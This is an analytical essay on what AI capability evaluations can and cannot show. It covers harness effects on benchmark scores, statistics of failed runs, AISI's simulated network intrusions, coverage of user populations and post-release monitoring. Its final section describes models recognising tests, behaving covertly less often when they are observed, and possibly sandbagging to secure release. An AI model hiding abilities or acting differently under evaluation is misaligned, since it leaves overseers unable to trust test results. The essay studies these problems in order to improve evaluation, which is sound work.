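| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

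At the "high" setting, switching only the harness, from Standard to the Provider Adapter, raised Astra's score by 45 points, while raising the reasoning effort from "high" to the maximum in the Standard harness added 8. Strangely, Astra did worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. The Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 for Astra's best result, compared with about $26,000 in the Standard harness.

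OpenAI had already explained part of the gap. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and summaries. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long enough. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later produced an even bigger gap.

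People who compare models can easily mix scores from different harnesses. A comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

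More recently, the makers of Strands Agents, another harness, claimed a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with the model's 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's figure for its own product and needs independent checking, though a gap that large no longer seems absurd.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. The higher score matters more to the hospital, because criminals will use whatever harness works best and have no reason to handicap their model for a fair comparison. However, assessors can't know whether they have found that harness.

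### What a failure rules out

If a model takes over a test network once, assessors know it can do so under those conditions. Further failures can lower the estimate of its success rate, but they can't show that it is unable to do it. If a model fails a hundred times and never succeeds, it may be unable to do the task in that setup, or it may succeed too rarely for the assessors to have seen it.

Simple arithmetic puts a limit on the second explanation. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of succeeding on every run and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

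highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were any higher, the model would fail every attempt less than 5% of the time. The last column below shows how often assessors would miss a model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts.

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of missing a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
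| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time. A hundred failures in a hundred runs are much stronger evidence that a model can't do the task, but a model with a 1% success rate would still fail every run 37% of the time.

A model with a 1% success rate can still be dangerous if many people use it. If criminals make 1,000 attempts on hospital networks, they should expect about ten successes, and at least one is almost certain. Criminals can also survive far more failures than an invading army can, because a failed attempt mostly wastes computing time, unless it leads the police to them.

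Careful assessors could run more tests, but they would need about 300 runs to lower the limit to 1%. A single success on the AISI range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in late 2026 typically cost $168 in computing. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Testing every model this way in every setup that might matter would cost far more.

The formula also applies only to the setups that were tested. If a harness discards a model's reasoning after every move, the model may fail a thousand times for that reason alone. The result would look very reassuring, even though the model might succeed in a different setup. More runs reduce the effect of luck, but assessors have to change the setup to find out whether it is holding the model back.

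At the time of AISI's April report, Mythos Preview had failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial systems. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10.

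The rise from 3 to 6 successes on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would put the newer one at least three successes ahead more than 10% of the time. The first successes on "Cooling Tower" make the improvement more believable. Even if the newer checkpoint was no better, anyone who concluded from the April failure that "Claude Mythos Preview" could not complete "Cooling Tower" would have been wrong by May, when a checkpoint with the same name completed it.

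### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from the hardest so far, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find.

The models started from a computer connected to the network, without a login. Their goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research part of the network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave them only this objective. The models formed hypotheses about the services they found, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

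Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The earlier formula can be applied in reverse to unbroken success, so 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still be a serious problem for the company's security staff.

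But a success proves an ability only under the conditions of the test, and these weren't quite the conditions AISI intended. An error in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. AISI also turned off the models' safeguards against helping with attacks and one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. Automated software defended individual machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.

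The result is still meaningful under these conditions, since real networks have badly configured routers too. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The fair conclusion is that both Astra models can take over a network like this from a position partly inside it. AISI plans to fix the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which would show how much the head start helped.

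Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI calls its own network hardened, and the same model beat it every time. Both findings could be right, because the two groups may mean different things by "hardened", or AISI may have given the model more time or a better harness. People who read only the summaries could form opposite beliefs about the model.

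Irregular's figures also suggest how GPT-5.6 Sol could fail every time where Astra always succeeded. On short, separate tasks in simulated network attacks, Sol scored 94% and Astra 100%. If an attack needs 32 steps and a single failed step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 94% of the time will finish about 14% of its attacks. At 99% per step it will finish 72%, and at 100% all of them. In real attacks a model can often retry a step, which makes failure less likely, and the steps in Zero Energy may have been harder than Irregular's tasks. Still, a modest gain on individual steps can produce a very large gain on the whole attack, so assessors who test only the steps may not anticipate it.

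### Barnett and Thiergart's limits two years later

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that studies catastrophic risks from AI, make the general case for caution about such tests. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that evaluations can establish lower bounds, since a model that completes a task can do at least that much. They add that even this knowledge may not apply far beyond the test. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but the problems real attackers work on don't come from a test set.

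Barnett and Thiergart also think evaluations can, in principle, assess whether people could misuse an existing model, provided the assessors are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of it. If skilled assessors with every advantage can't make the model useful for an attack, amateurs presumably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the evaluations of 2024 met this condition, particularly when the attackers are hostile states.

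"What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do" lists four limits of evaluations. They cannot establish upper bounds on ability, reliably forecast the abilities of future models, assess the risk from models that act on their own in harmful ways, or find dangers nobody thought to look for. The paper calls these limits fundamental because more thorough testing of the same kind won't remove them.

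Later results support the first limit. Their main example was a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of software flaw. When another team put the same model in a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The gap between ARC Prize's two scores for Astra is the same effect in a model two generations newer. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

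A failed evaluation can be strong evidence that an ability is missing if the assessors tried hard enough, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they write that it isn't. If three teams with different harnesses and generous budgets all fail to get a model past the first of 32 steps, three amateurs are unlikely to get it through all of them, though nobody has proved that they can't. Barnett and Thiergart partly concede this when they say that, for misuse, assessors need to consider only the abilities that people can bring out. A developer often needs an upper bound on what amateurs can do with one model this year, which is much more limited than an upper bound on what the model can do.

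Such a bound also holds only for a short time. AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, which the public can't do, and Barnett and Thiergart say assessors need this sort of advantage. The advantage disappears when a company publishes a comparable model for anyone to download, because attackers can then remove the safeguards, retrain the model and try as many harnesses as they like. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, citing AISI's work, says downloadable models are four to six months behind the most advanced ones and expects abilities comparable to Astra's in downloadable models during 2027, Help Net Security reports.

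AISI's forecasts have underestimated how quickly models are improving at hacking. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

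Developers often hope that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear early enough to give notice of dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart warn that precursors may arrive too late, or at the same time as the danger. In this case there was some notice. A model took over a weakly defended network in April, and by December others had taken over a better-defended one. Observers could have guessed from the April result that this would happen eventually, but to predict when, they would have needed to know how quickly models would improve, and AISI's trend estimates had underestimated the pace.

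The limit on models that act on their own still applies, partly because a model that recognises a test might fail it deliberately. Barnett and Thiergart point out that assessors can try to prevent this by training the model on examples of the dangerous task, but they have no examples of an attack that humans have never thought of.

Zero Energy weakens the last limit a little. Its builders set a goal without specifying a route, and the models found ways in that nobody had planted. Assessors can therefore discover a method they hadn't listed beforehand, which an analyst can't do with photographs of a frontier. They still have to think of the goal, however, and testing whether a model can steal an administrator's password won't show what it could do in a phone call to a hospital's help desk.

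### Judging by capability

Grabo rejected the military advice to "judge capability, not intent", partly because most countries that could attack a neighbour don't. The advice seems much more suitable for AI and is a good guide to what to test, because assessors can measure what a model does in a simulated network without knowing what any particular criminal intends.

Testing an AI system directly is less useful for deciding how worried to be. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The same ability could help Firefox's developers repair the flaws or help criminals attack the browser's users, depending on who gets the list first. OpenAI limited the model to approved security customers, so it was judging the users as well as the capability.

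Grabo's objection applies to AI with at least as much force as it does to armies. Both can be used for defense or attack, but the four divisions at the border belong to one government, which can use them in only a limited number of ways. The same general-purpose model can help a hospital's security staff and someone attacking the hospital. Many people have an ability that could do harm, but few use it that way, and measuring the ability won't identify those few.

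A dispute about Mythos Preview also shows that test scores alone don't establish how dangerous a model is. Anthropic thought the model was dangerous enough to justify launching an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Even if the two models were equally capable, this wouldn't show that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Both models might be dangerous, or one company might have stronger safeguards or choose its customers more carefully.

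Haigh said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help, because of the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The first judgement is about what the test measured, while the second also relies on knowledge of the potential victims, which testing the model would not supply.

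The capability rule would be most useful if it could rule models out, because if nobody can get a model to do something dangerous, it doesn't matter who wants to. But tests support the finding that nobody can least well, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart give.

In the hospital case, a high score means the model could do serious harm. To estimate how much harm it will do, the developer also needs to know who will have access to the model, whether its safeguards will stop them, and how well hospitals defend themselves. Two developers whose models score the same could reasonably make different decisions if one plans to sell its model to 200 vetted security firms and the other to publish its model for anyone to download.

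## The range of users and uses that tests cannot cover

The list that the president's analysts wrote for the neighbouring government had only four entries. A developer that sells its model to 200 vetted security firms could still ask each firm how it plans to use the model. But if the developer opens the model to the public, it will have millions of users, many of whom won't know what they want from the model until they have tried it.

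### Six million combinations

Coverage is the share of the relevant users, uses and settings about which a set of tests gives evidence. Suppose assessors distinguish 50 kinds of user, from bored teenagers to state hacking units, and 200 goals, such as locking a hospital's patient records. Users might give the model any of 20 tools, such as a command line or a phone line, and work in any of 30 settings, such as a small clinic's network. The number of combinations is:

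50 × 200 × 20 × 30 = 6,000,000

If the assessors test 5,000 different combinations, they cover less than 0.1% of the total. A successful run on one of AISI's hacking ranges typically cost $168. At that price, running every combination once would cost about $1 billion.

The numbers of users, goals, tools and settings are invented, and many of the combinations make no sense. A phone line, for example, won't help anyone guess passwords on a stolen laptop. But the count is too low in one way, because it gives each user only one tool. If each user can pick any two of the 20 tools, there are 190 possible pairs, and the total rises to 57 million.

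An invasion could also happen in thousands of ways, counting every possible route and start time. Analysts can ignore most of these differences because calling up the reserves helps against nearly every version. Counting combinations therefore exaggerates the problem when one piece of evidence or one precaution covers many of them.

### What one test reveals about other uses

Many of the six million combinations depend on the same few skills. A model that can take over an administrator's account in a clinic can probably do it in a school, and it makes little difference whether a thief or a vandal is giving the instructions. Suppose 40 of the 200 goals require this skill and a command line. One good test of the skill would then give some evidence about 50 × 40 × 30 = 60,000 combinations. If other skills each covered that many combinations, with no overlap, 100 tests would give some evidence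 about all six million.

How much evidence a clean result gives depends on the test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs works this out for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. She asks how much a clean result should change the view of someone who is unsure whether a model does harm at a certain rate or at half that rate. The table applies her results to a test of 520 prompts, the size of one public test set, and shows how often each rate would produce harm in 100 million conversations a day.

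| Harm rate in question | How much likelier a clean result is at half that rate | Harmful conversations a day at the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 times | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times | 10,000 |

A clean result is good evidence against common harms but almost no evidence against rare ones. More prompts help, but even with 100,000 of them, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. It applies to the rate at which the test prompts produce harm, which may differ from the rate in real use.

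A few well-chosen tests can provide much more evidence than a large set of ordinary prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, skilled testers get harmful help from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable model 10% of the time. A single failed attempt is therefore nine times as likely with the acceptable model. Testers would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But a method of attack that works on 90% of both dangerous and acceptable models doesn't help testers tell them apart.

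Kaur adds that one test can count as evidence about thousands of other uses only if its inputs resemble what people will really ask and a pass reflects some general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test. Abilities seem to meet these conditions better than safeguards. A model that has learned to take over one kind of account has probably learned something it can use on others. Refusals are more fragile, and Kaur cites work by Broomfield and colleagues on how a model's safe behaviour can fail to carry over to a differently structured prompt with the same meaning. Assessors therefore need not worry much about skipping most combinations when they are measuring a skill, but they should worry much more when they are checking that a model will refuse.

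### Eight weeks to test one combination

A model's usefulness also depends on whether the person using it can apply its help. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test whether models also helped beginners in a laboratory.

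Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. They got objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The judges did not know which group had produced each result.

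Four participants with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main measure. Chance could easily explain that difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. So few people finished the harder tasks that the researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

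The result is weak evidence that the models gave no uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

Participants in the trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each in a fully equipped laboratory, or about 22,600 hours in total. The result was uncertain and covered only one kind of user with one broad goal in one setting. A laboratory that ran such trials back to back could finish about six a year.

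AI developers release models faster than that. The trial began on 26 June with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The AI group got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so the models under test changed during the trial. The study came out on 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, going by the dates in its March report on how people use Claude (Anthropic 2026).

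The trial is evidence against inferring most uses of a model from a few tests of skill. The models had the relevant biological knowledge, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices couldn't tell when an answer was wrong or think of the right follow-up question. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A trained biologist might have got much more out of the same models, but this trial can't show how much.

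The trial offers slight support for grouping similar users. The researchers found no sign that prior experience of biology or AI changed how much the models helped. But they could check this only for growing cells, the one laboratory task they thought had enough successes to analyse. All the participants were also close to beginners.

### Listing hazards systematically

Assessors who can run only a few tests need a good way to decide which uses to worry about. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem and use probabilistic risk assessment. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a version for general-purpose AI. They complain that assessors currently test a selection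 of well-known dangers and seldom record why they chose them.

The assessors work through a catalogue of a system's "aspects", which include what it can do, what it knows and what its surroundings let it do. For each aspect, they look for hazards, including ones close to those already on the list, and trace the causal path between the aspect and the harm in both directions. They give each path a band for likelihood and another for severity, perhaps a factor of ten wide, because nobody has the data for an exact probability. They also record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

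This might have helped the assessors in the hospital case, who tested the model's skill with malicious code and never considered a phone call to the help desk. If they had gone through the catalogue, they would have found that the model can speak in a convincing voice, knows how hospitals work and may have access to a phone line. Starting from the harm would also have led them to the phone call. An attacker needs an administrator's password to lock the patient records, so the assessors would have asked who can give one out or reset it.

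The method works less well for AI than for reactors. An engineer can break a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the figures. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model doesn't divide into parts like these, and that it may fail in ways nobody has put in the diagram. The likelihood bands therefore depend heavily on judgement. Writing the guesses down still helps, because an outsider can see which assumption to dispute. But a catalogue, like a set of written scenarios, covers only the categories people chose for it, and the assessors still have to pick which of its millions of combinations to examine.

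Assessors also need to add risks that they discover unexpectedly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chip maker NVIDIA only 10% for how its safety framework uses red-team findings, because the framework allowed only for risks that NVIDIA had specified in advance. The review recommends open-ended testing, and says that when testers find a new danger, the company should also reconsider its estimates in other areas that the danger might affect. For example, if testers found that a model could persuade help desk staff to reveal a password, the company should reassess the risk of bank fraud.

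### Watching what people do with a model

Once people are using a model, its developer can look for uses that nobody listed, though privacy is an obvious obstacle. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that lets the company study conversations without its analysts reading them. An AI model records the topic and other features of each conversation, and the tool groups similar conversations. The AI model then writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details, and the analysts see only the groups. Anthropic contrasts this with tests, which "rely on knowing what to look for in advance".

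Its analysis of a million conversations produced thousands of small groups, including people who wanted dreams interpreted and people who wanted hints for crosswords. It also revealed misuse that tests of single conversations could hardly have found. A network of automated accounts was using Claude to write spam for search engines, but no individual conversation broke the rules, so the operation was visible only in the pattern across accounts. The analysis also showed that the company's safety filters sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked for a translation. An assessor could easily have tested translation requests for this problem, but only with a reason to think of it.

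In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had let outsiders use the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Three research groups each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from that spring (Anthropic, 2026). A Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves, so an assessor who planned tests around that belief would have neglected much of what users were doing.

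An Anthropic study of 207,049 sessions, published in November, found that scientists used Claude for data analysis more than anything else. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance to their results. Someone who predicted scientists' use of a model from those rankings would have got the order wrong.

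The tool makes mistakes that are hard for outsiders to catch. Claude sorts the conversations into groups, which can be misleading if a question is badly worded, and nobody can open the conversations to check. Anthropic had the outside researchers first try their questions on a public collection of chats, which they could read. That collection contains more casual use than Anthropic's own data, and some questions that worked on it failed on Anthropic's.

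Analysts can also misjudge which users to watch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, whose operators ranged from suspected state-backed groups to politically motivated individuals. Its investigators say that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a skilled team. Anthropic (2026) also questions whether attackers' technical skill is a good measure of how dangerous they are, in a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking. A threat model that separates three ordinary criminals from a state hacking unit relies on some ranking of attackers by skill.

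This evidence comes from a company describing its own product and how closely it watches for misuse, although the outside researchers were free to publish unwelcome results. The evidence also comes late, because the company learns of a harmful use only after somebody has tried it, and sometimes only because an outsider noticed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources among the ways its staff find misuse.

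### Estimating the uses nobody has seen

Even a million conversations won't include everything people do with a model. A statistical method from the 1940s gives an estimate of how much is missing. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to the work of Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War. Their estimate, now known as Good–Turing, is very simple:

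chance that the next use is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ uses in the sample

Suppose an analyst sorts a million conversations into kinds and finds 2,000 kinds that appear only once. The analyst would estimate that 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.2%, of all conversations are of kinds the sample missed. If people hold 100 million conversations with the model each day, that is about 200,000 conversations a day. The sample size matches the million conversations Anthropic used for its February 2026 data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026). The other figures are invented.

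The formula works because the next conversation to arrive is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the million and set aside. Someone who had read all the others would find the one set aside new only if it was the only example of its kind, which is true of 2,000 conversations in the million.

The 200,000 conversations might be just 500 kinds of use that occur 400 times each, and most would be as harmless as the crossword hints. The estimate is also fairly precise in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a limit on its average squared error, which for a million independent conversations implies a typical error of at most about 0.08 percentage points.

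Software testers already use the method. A program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to break it. *STADS* (2018) treats the software's different behaviours as species and the fuzzer as a naturalist collecting specimens. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), if a long run has exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that another input will expose one. This bound covers only inputs the fuzzer might generate, and an attacker may use others.

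An estimate for an AI model has similar limits, and some of its own. It depends heavily on what the analyst counts as a kind of conversation. The chance that the next conversation will be of a new kind is 100% if every conversation counts as unique, and zero if the only kinds are "work" and "leisure". An analyst who cares about hospitals would want to separate users practising a phone call to a help desk from users practising for a job interview, but a tool that groups conversations by general topic might put them together.

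The estimate can miss misuse that looks like a familiar kind of conversation. If criminals describe their attack as a security exercise, for example, the tool may group it with thousands of genuine exercises. The formula also treats the next conversation as another random draw from the same population, but criminals who find one approach blocked will try another. In its September report, Anthropic says that persistent attackers continually test its safeguards and look for ways round them.

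The estimate is weakest for rare uses that would do great harm. A use that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. At 100 million conversations a day, people would attempt it about ten times daily, yet it would contribute almost nothing to the 0.2%. An error of 0.08 percentage points is thousands of times larger than this use's share of conversations. Better statistics won't remove the difficulty, because *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can accurately estimate the proportion of unseen cases for every possible population. The formula also doesn't account for harm, so it counts a new kind of crossword and a new kind of weapon equally.

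The mix of users and uses also changes over time. Anthropic (2026) reported in June 2026 that people had mostly chatted with Claude a year earlier but were increasingly giving it long tasks to carry out alone, so chat transcripts no longer fully captured what they were doing. A sample from the spring of 2025 would have been a poor guide to these newer uses. Use also varies with the time of year. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each relied on a single week of data, but it now samples continuously.

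Privacy rules also keep outsiders from seeing rare uses. Anthropic's tool hides any group with too few users or conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports only figures that combine more than 200 users. These rules hide every use seen only once, and those are the uses the Good–Turing formula counts. A developer could count them internally and publish only the total, which would reveal nothing about any single user.

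### Models that anyone can download

All of this monitoring depends on people using the model through the developer's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), anyone with suitable equipment can run a private copy. The developer never sees those conversations, so it can't notice that a use is spreading, and it has no account to ban if it learns of one.

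The developer can still get some evidence of how people use the model. Many people will pay a hosting company to run it, and the developer may sell access itself, so either could analyse those conversations. But the sample would leave out people who ran a private copy because they had something to hide. The developer might also learn from published studies of how people use similar models such as Claude, which would at least reveal ordinary uses it hadn't expected. Beyond that, it would have to wait for victims, police or researchers to report harm.

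Publishing a model's weights therefore makes the work before release much more important. The developer can't withdraw the copies afterwards, so it has to find the dangerous uses beforehand by listing and testing them. If it kept control of the model, it could let a few thousand people use it, watch for surprises and then admit more. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could spread from leading models to widely available ones before anyone has developed adequate safeguards.

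### Counterterrorism has many attackers too

Much intelligence warning is less tidy than the example of the neighbour's four divisions. A security service watching for terrorism doesn't know who the attackers are, and they may not belong to any group. They can choose among countless targets, and past attackers have used aircraft, lorries, home-made bombs and kitchen knives. The possible plots would also run to millions if they were counted in the same way as the uses of an AI model.

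Security services cope partly by looking for steps that many plots share. Someone planning a bombing has to get or make explosives, whatever the target, so police can ask shops to report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals without first imagining each attack. AI assessors use the same reasoning when they test whether a model can take over an administrator's account. This approach works badly for attacks that require almost no preparation, which for AI probably include fraud that needs only one persuasive letter.

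Both jobs also require finding very few offenders among many innocent people. If 100 of 100 million daily conversations are dangerous, a filter that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000 will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 1% of its alerts will be right. Anthropic found that its own filters had flagged job seekers asking for help with their CVs and people discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

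A developer that runs its own model has an advantage over the police. Every request passes through its computers, including those from people it has no reason to suspect, and it can test the model to see what those people could get from it. No security service sees as much of what potential attackers are doing, and few citizens would want one to. If the three criminals download a model and run it at home, the developer can no longer see their requests, and the police have to find them in the usual ways.

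## Systems that respond to being tested

In 1973 the Egyptian army knew that Israeli lookouts were watching it, so it sent soldiers to fish along the canal to make the army look relaxed. Assessors would watch a model attack the copied hospital network in much the same way, but so far they have been able to assume that the model behaves as it would anywhere else. If a model can tell that the network is a copy and acts differently as a result, the assessors could be misled by what they see, somewhat as the Israelis were.

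### Recognising, reacting and hiding

People who worry about AI models "gaming" their tests can mean either of two behaviors, which require quite different evidence. A model may react to being tested without hiding an ability, like a learner driver who checks her mirrors more than usual because she knows she is taking a driving test. Or it may hide an ability, like a conscript who pretends that he can't read the eye chart.

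| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Innocent explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | Its reasoning mentions a test, or it can tell tests from real use better than chance | It suspects a test nearly everywhere |
| It behaves differently because of this | Its behaviour changes when assessors change only the signs that it is in a test | The changed version is also easier or clearer |
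| It deliberately hides an ability | It can do a task that it failed in the test, and its reasoning or internal workings show that it failed in order to mislead | A poor harness, bad luck, or a refusal to do something harmful |

If the model stalls at the hospital administrator's account and its reasoning includes a remark that the network looks artificial, that supports only the first claim. To check the second, the assessors could run 100 attempts on the existing network and 100 on a version full of old emails and half-finished spreadsheets. If the model succeeds 10 times on the existing network and 30 times on the fuller version, recognition may be the reason, although the emails might also have given it useful clues. Even a clear result would not establish the third claim, because the model might put less effort into tasks that look unreal. For that claim, the assessors would want something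 like a passage of reasoning in which the model plans to fail so that the developer will release it.

The UK AI Security Institute draws a further distinction within the first claim, between a model's propensity to distinguish tests from real use and its ability to do so. A model might seldom raise the question of whether it is being tested, yet answer it well when asked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which also tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research.

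### From 2% to 20.6%

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness, or a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. The measure relied on what the model wrote in its reasoning, so the rise could mean that the model noticed more tests, mentioned them more often, or both. It also doesn't show how well the model could tell tests from real use, since that depends on how often it suspected a test when there wasn't one.

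The same research addressed the second claim. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, it found causal evidence that models behave covertly less often when they are aware of being tested. Tests of behaviour therefore understate how often models act covertly in real use, and they can also show a false trend. Suppose a model acts covertly in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 6% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the assessors will see covert behaviour in 5% of them. If a later version suspects a test in 80% of runs, they will see it in 2%. The developer could announce that it had more than halved the problem, even though the model would behave exactly as before with real users.

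Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the company's tests of the model, suggests that counting how often a model mentions being tested won't be a reliable way to track all this for long. Thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report that the model mentioned being tested less than Opus 4.5 had, but that other analysis, inside and outside the company, suggests it can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. The blogger had expected something like this, reasoning that such mentions should peak in models clever enough to notice a test but not clever enough to stop mentioning it.

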